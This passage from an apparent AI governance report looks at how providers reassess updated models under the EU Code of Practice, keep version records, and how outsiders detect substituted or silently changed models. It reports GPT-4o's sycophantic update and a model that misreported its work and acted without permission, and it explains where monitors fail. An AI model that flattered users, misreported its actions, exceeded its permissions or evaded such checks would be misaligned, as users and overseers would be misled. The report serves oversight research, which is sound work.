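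- with weights of 80% and 20%: 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = −0.6, so training favours honesty
- with weights of 70% and 30%: 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.1, so training favours flattery

#### What the tests missed

The update did well in automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but those that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

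None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this problem. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that uses them.

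#### How OpenAI withdrew it

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours. A system prompt that can quickly reduce a bad tendency could presumably increase one too, so a provider can't treat every new system prompt as harmless.

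Reverting to an earlier version makes that version's assessment relevant again but doesn't show that the assessment was adequate. GPT-4o stayed in use, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model. The article doesn't connect the lawsuits to the April update, and cautions that the reported associations don't prove the chatbot caused the harm.

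#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle effect. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin but compared the later one to a good report on a service outage.

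Two later updates give some idea of how OpenAI has applied these promises. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission. OpenAI cancelled its release. OpenAI did release an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the update to be briefer and less flattering, but that it made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures.

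The new Luna's score on a mental health test also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error for the new version was about 0.97. If the old version's was similar and the two results were independent, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI may reasonably have decided that less flattery was worth some extra errors. But its release note gave no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders could see what had got worse but couldn't tell how much flattery had decreased.

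#### Whether the Code would have caught it

The Code came out in July 2025, after the GPT-4o update. Even if it had applied, sycophancy might not have qualified as a systemic risk. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers only "strategic" distortion, and GPT-4o's flattery seems to have been an accident of training. The Code does list public mental health among the areas providers should consider, but they must then judge whether the risk is specific to the most capable models.

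Triggering a full assessment would also have depended on OpenAI knowing that the model's tendencies had changed materially, which its tests didn't show. A longer assessment of biology and cyber capabilities wouldn't have revealed the change either, but a short sycophancy test or an open-ended comparison of the old and new versions' answers might well have.

### How small updates add up

A provider that updates a model every week makes 26 updates between six-monthly reports. If each adds half a point to the model's score on a cyber test, the score rises by 13 points, although no single update looks material. As with chained reference models, the solution is to compare each version with the last fully assessed one.

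The wording of Measure 7.6 supports measuring change from the last version assessed. A provider has to ask whether its justification still holds, and it wrote that justification about the version it had assessed. Under the exception for unchanged models, the provider also measures change from the last report it sent to the AI Office. The general trigger names no starting point for deciding whether capabilities "have changed" materially, but measuring from last week's version would defeat the rule's purpose.

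Changes are also easier to detect over the longer comparison. On a test with 1,550 shared items and a standard error of 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, a provider could clearly detect a 13-point rise but couldn't distinguish a half-point rise from chance.

Adding up test scores will still miss some combinations. Suppose a provider gives a model a new tool, more reasoning effort and a looser filter in three separate updates. Each makes successful misuse 30% more likely, and the provider's limit for a material change is 50%. If the effects multiply, the total is

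1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2,

so misuse is now more than twice as likely. Only a test of the final combination would measure this reliably. The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way within a single release.

The choice of starting point can determine whether a version seems to have improved. The October update made GPT-6 Luna less accurate than it had been three weeks earlier, but the model still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. A provider that could choose its comparison after seeing the results could nearly always find one that looked good. Providers should therefore move the starting point only after a full assessment.

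### How often to reassess

A provider may not recognise a material change until it looks for one, which is a reason to run full assessments frequently. But these assessments would delay updates. If each took the 20 business days the Code suggests, a weekly update would be out of date before its evaluation had finished, and a fix for a jailbreak would reach users late.

Light tests can considerably reduce the time spent reassessing updated models. Suppose a provider makes 50 updates a year, five of which are material. A full assessment takes 20 days. A light test takes two days, catches 80% of the material updates and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

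| Approach | Days of testing a year | Material updates missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of every update | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | None, if the assessment is perfect |
| Light test of every update, full assessment of those flagged | 50 × 2 + (4 + 4.5) × 20 = 270 | 1 |

The combined approach takes about a quarter of the time. The missed update would stay in use until someone noticed a problem or the six-month assessment found it. Missing one update is acceptable if the model is far below every danger threshold. For a model close to a threshold, it would be better to make the light tests more sensitive and accept more false alarms, or to release material changes less often.

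More reports would also strain the regulator. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If ten companies each sent an updated report on one model every month, the AI Office would receive 120 a year, compared with 20 on the six-month schedule. It would probably read most of them less carefully. The AI Office can also learn of problems through the channels that, according to Mätzler, it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

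The AI Office could help most by explaining what "material" means for particular risks. It could, for example, publish sample cases like the five in the table and state that providers must measure change from the last full assessment. It could do this when it reviews the Code, which the European Commission says will happen at least every two years.

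## Recording versions and checking that the tested one is the one in use

A risk assessment covers the versions that the provider tested, but customers use whatever the provider's servers are running that day. Comparing the two requires a record of exactly what the provider tested and what it later put into service. Outsiders usually can't see such records, although they can learn a lot from a model's answers.

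### What a version record needs

A test score belongs to one combination of weights, system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards. The record should identify each of them, along with the dates and the parent version, which is the version that the provider trained further or modified to make this one. An entry for the coding version in the earlier example might look like this (the details are invented):

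| Item | As tested | As released |
|---|---|---|
| Name | coding-7 | "Coder 2" |
| Weights | Hash 9f3a…c1, 16-bit | Hash 9f3a…c1, 16-bit |
| Parent version | coding-6, before reinforcement learning on programming tasks | The same |
| System prompt | Prompt 14 | Prompt 15 |
| Tools and scaffolding | Terminal; 50 attempts per task | Terminal and web search; customers' own scaffolding |
| Settings | Maximum effort; 10 million tokens per attempt | Medium effort unless the customer changes it |
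| Safeguards | Trained refusals; cyber filter off | Trained refusals; cyber filter 3.2 |
| Dates | 3–6 March 2026 | From 20 March 2026 |
| Result | Network attack test, version 5: 62 of 200 tasks | Not tested |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same weights without exchanging them. Saving identical weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. The hash doesn't cover the prompt or the filters, which need their own entries.

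In this example, the provider sold the same weights it tested. Switching the filter off was sensible, since the test was meant to measure capability. But the provider added web search after the test, and nobody knows what the model can do with it. Someone who saw only "Coder 2: 31%" could not tell that the model was tested without web search.

Recording each version's parent helps the provider trace problems discovered later. If the provider learns that somebody tampered with the training data for coding-6, it can use the record to find every version descended from coding-6.

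The record should also include small serving options. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI added an "Ultrafast" mode to GPT-6.1 Sol, which customers select with a setting in the request, without changing the model name. OpenAI describes it only as a way to get tokens faster. The answers may well be just as good, but testers can't check that unless they record which mode they used.

### What the Code requires providers to record

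Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, the Model Report must describe the versions on the market or in use. It must also explain how the provider developed the model, how the model differs from the provider's others, and how the provider intends it to behave, including the system prompt. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report how it ran and scored every evaluation relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare across versions and settings.

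Samwald and colleagues also require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples help the AI Office check which version the provider tested. For example, if a provider reports testing a helpful-only version but two of the five transcripts contain refusals, the AI Office has reason to question the report.

The report must also outline how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. The AI Office can compare this forecast with what the provider later releases.

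The Code doesn't explicitly require a unique identifier for each version. A provider could describe "a coding version with a reduced cyber filter" and leave the AI Office to guess which API name it corresponds to. But the Code's quality standard for evaluations includes reproducibility, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A provider could hardly demonstrate that without knowing exactly which version it had tested, so there is a good argument that it needs identifiers anyway. The AI Office would avoid the guesswork by asking for hashes and API names.

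Each updated Model Report must contain a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. The changelog records changes to the report, not to the model, so a provider can update a model every week and add nothing to the changelog for months if none of the updates triggers a new report.

Providers must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and the systems built on it for at least ten years after the model "has been placed on the market". They must keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The ten-year rule is ambiguous for a model with many versions. Suppose a provider first sells a model in 2027 and releases a new version in 2033. If the ten years run from the first sale, the provider could discard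 the new version's documents in 2037, after four years. Counting from each version's release makes more sense, and the glossary's flexible definition of "model" allows that reading.

These retention rules do not require the provider to keep the model's weights. Under the Code's security rules, the duty to protect the weights can end when they are securely deleted. A provider could therefore have a complete record of a test but be unable to repeat it because the weights are gone.

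Customers can lose access much sooner. *Clarification needed*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a notice that OpenAI planned to shut down API access to four dated GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. Three of them date from August 2025, which gives outside researchers about 16 months to repeat a published test. OpenAI may keep the weights for longer, but people outside the company couldn't use them.

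### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Developers offer dated snapshots so that customers can stay on one version. OpenAI says snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias, by contrast, is a name that the developer can redirect to a newer snapshot.

It can be hard to tell a pinned model ID from an alias. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes every Claude model ID as a pinned snapshot, but pinned IDs stopped ending in a date with the Claude 4.6 generation. Anthropic explains elsewhere in its documentation that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is therefore fixed, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer dateless names can switch to a later snapshot, which is an understandable mistake because the older ones can.

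OpenAI lists only one name for GPT-6 Astra, the undated `gpt-6-astra`, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases. A customer can't tell from the name whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

Other names are meant to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT's paid plans, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it was switched to a different version on 6 August 2026 and again on 7 October. Two researchers who tested `chat-latest` a few days apart in October could have tested different versions. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models instead for products that customers depend on. In May, according to its release notes, OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the name.

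A public changelog that records every change to an alias makes it easier to tell which snapshot a past test used. Without one, people have to reconstruct the history. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed where each alias currently pointed, which is useful today but doesn't show which snapshot a test used last year.

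Pinning fixes the model a customer asks for, but the provider may still change the filters around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 two days after release.

#### Routing between models

A request for one model can also be answered by another. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent requests to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 is another kind of routing, triggered by safety classifiers.

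Someone who tests a routed product measures a mixture. If 90% of requests go to a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and 10% go to one that does so 6% of the time, the measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%,

which is true of neither model. It may not even be true of the product in ordinary use, because test prompts can trigger the router more or less often than customers' requests do. The provider should record which model answered each test prompt. Outside testers need the same information, or a way to switch the router off.

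Providers also misroute requests by accident. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A record of only the intended configuration would have been wrong during those weeks, so providers also need to log what their servers actually run.

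### When a published score belongs to another version

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and publicised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the entry was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its weights differed from the ones people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

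Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but most readers would still have assumed that a score advertised at Maverick's launch belonged to the version they could use. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules.

The same mix-up between versions could distort a safety test, in either direction, as well as a measure of popularity with voters. A provider might publish the refusal rate of a carefully tuned version and release one that refuses less. The comparison across versions that Measure 7.3 requires would reveal this to the AI Office, provided that the released version had its own score.

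#### Early checkpoints given to evaluators

Evaluators who test a model before its release often have to use an unfinished version. METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, come from an early checkpoint. A later checkpoint of the same model performed noticeably better in AISI's attack simulations, so the choice of checkpoint can affect the results.

An early checkpoint's results are usually only a lower limit on what the final version can do, so they are much stronger evidence that a danger exists than that none does. If the checkpoint can already carry out a serious attack, the released model very probably can too, unless later training removed the ability.

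The test is even weaker evidence of the product's tendencies. Developers often use the last stages of training to change how a model behaves, including what it refuses and whether it stays within its instructions, so an early checkpoint may behave better or worse than the product. The test provides no evidence about filters that the developer adds afterwards.

Early testing is still useful because it gives the developer time to act on the results before release. The best remedy is a short second test. The evaluator could keep back some of its tasks, run them on both the checkpoint and the release candidate, and investigate further if the scores differ. If there is no time before release, evaluators can use their access under Measure 3.5 to make the comparison afterwards. In either case, the evaluator should publish the checkpoint's date and identifier next to the score, and the developer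 should disclose how much training followed that checkpoint.

### Detecting a substitute from the answers

A company that sells access to a model has an incentive to secretly substitute a smaller one, because the smaller model costs less to run and a single answer rarely reveals the switch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the auditor's task as determining whether the advertised model is the one answering, and notes that substitution may also be unintentional.

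The clearest evidence of the problem comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had used 17 "shadow APIs" in 187 academic papers. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. The team examined 24 endpoints from three of the services (an endpoint is one model offered by one seller). Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models, and another three deviated substantially.

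The differences were large enough to make research results unreliable. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Some endpoints had nearly twice the official model's harmfulness score, while others scored lower. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and they don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't examine. The results show that a safety study run through a reseller may have tested a different model, but they don't suggest that the official APIs substitute models.

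#### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can compare that copy's answers with the API's. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) counts how many characters or tokens differ between answers. If the API's answers differ from the reference answers more than answers within each group differ from one another, the two groups probably come from different models. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the reference copy, then checks how the API's choices rank by the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from top to bottom over many prompts.

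Honest sellers make this difficult, because they use different settings. One may add a default system prompt and another may penalise repetition, and both change the answers without changing the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for that. It runs each answer through the reference copy and calculates how surprising the copy finds it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

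Different settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The method cancels most of that shift by adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the average score is about zero. A substitute model that handles only some requests leaves a few answers with unusually high scores. The method counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than a difference in settings alone would produce.

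The researchers tested this on 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, then on mixtures in which a cheaper model answered some of the requests. Each honest endpoint triggered false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10% of them, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests caught none of the main substitutes under the same conditions, but this comparison deserves some caution because the company adapted those tests itself and was comparing them with its own method.

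The results for Qwen3.8-27B, with requests like an ordinary user's, show where the method struggles:

| Substitute | Detected when it answers 10% of requests | Detected at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another company | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |

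The last row is the worrying one for risk assessment, because a large developer is much more likely to confuse successive versions of one model than to have its model replaced by a rival's, and the method missed the older version almost completely. The same older version was far easier to detect when another company served it, so detecting a version at one company doesn't guarantee that the method will detect it at another.

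An audit costs under $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs the weights of the advertised model. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, only the developer, or someone it trusts with a copy of the weights, could run the audit.

### Detecting a silent change

An outsider without the weights can still compare an API with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, on a logarithmic scale. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages them over many requests and measures how far the averages have moved:

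S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|.

To test whether S is more than noise, the method repeatedly pools the earlier and later readings, splits them at random, and counts how often the difference is at least as large. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The team followed 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

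They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring about the company's snapshots, but they observed the endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years. The true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 0.4 changes per endpoint per year (the 95% upper limit). They also set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed smaller changes.

The method works only where the API returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use only the output text. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are this close, tiny variations in the computation determine which one it picks, so both appear over repeated requests. Even a slight change to the weights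 can break the tie, after which only one appears.

Suppose the two tokens are equally likely and the auditor sends the prompt three times. Even if nothing has changed, all three answers will be the same with probability

2 × (½)³ = 25%,

so one prompt proves little. With five such prompts, the chance that every one gives three identical answers is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The researchers used five prompts with three requests each, although their test compares the full set of frequencies instead of requiring all five ties to break.

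They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven had no such confirmation. Monitoring one of these endpoints hourly would cost about $0.52 a year. Expensive frontier models would cost more to monitor, and the method doesn't work on some reasoning models because they don't reveal the first token they generate.

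Neither method can identify what changed, because new chips or serving software can look like new weights. A provider that recognised the monitoring prompts could also handle them differently. Monitoring that starts on release day can't show whether the released model matches the tested version. An evaluator could check this by recording the model's probabilities or tied prompts during pre-release testing and checking them again on the public API. A match would be good evidence that little had changed, while a mismatch wouldn't prove substitution but would be a reason to ask the provider for its records.

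### What hardware and regulators could add

Hardware can provide stronger evidence than a model's answers can. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that can sign a statement of what it has loaded, which is called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes loading the model, test code and test data into this environment, running the tests there, and publishing the signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The provider could keep the model's weights private from the auditor, who wouldn't have to show the provider the test questions.

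Nvidia's H100 AI chips already have a built-in trusted environment, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that using it for regulation still needs research and development. Google and Amazon both sell trusted environments, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither offers them for requests to models through its main AI service (Vertex AI for Google, Bedrock for Amazon).

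Attestation also verifies only what the signed statement covers. The statement has to include the model's weights, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments include them today. Similarly, a statement that covered the weights but not the system prompt or filters would miss the changes that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

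With existing hardware, the AI Office could use its enforcement powers to ask for a provider's version records and server logs and check that the hashes in them match. It could also have the provider run a few hundred prompts on the stored, tested weights under supervision, then send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account. This would allow the more powerful comparisons with a reference copy while keeping the weights inside the company.

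Such checks would be most useful when no outsider tested the model beforehand. Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI therefore had no pre-release results of its own to compare with the released version. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. If such a team had access to the servers, it could see which weights, prompts and filters were in use, and would need to infer much less from the model's answers.
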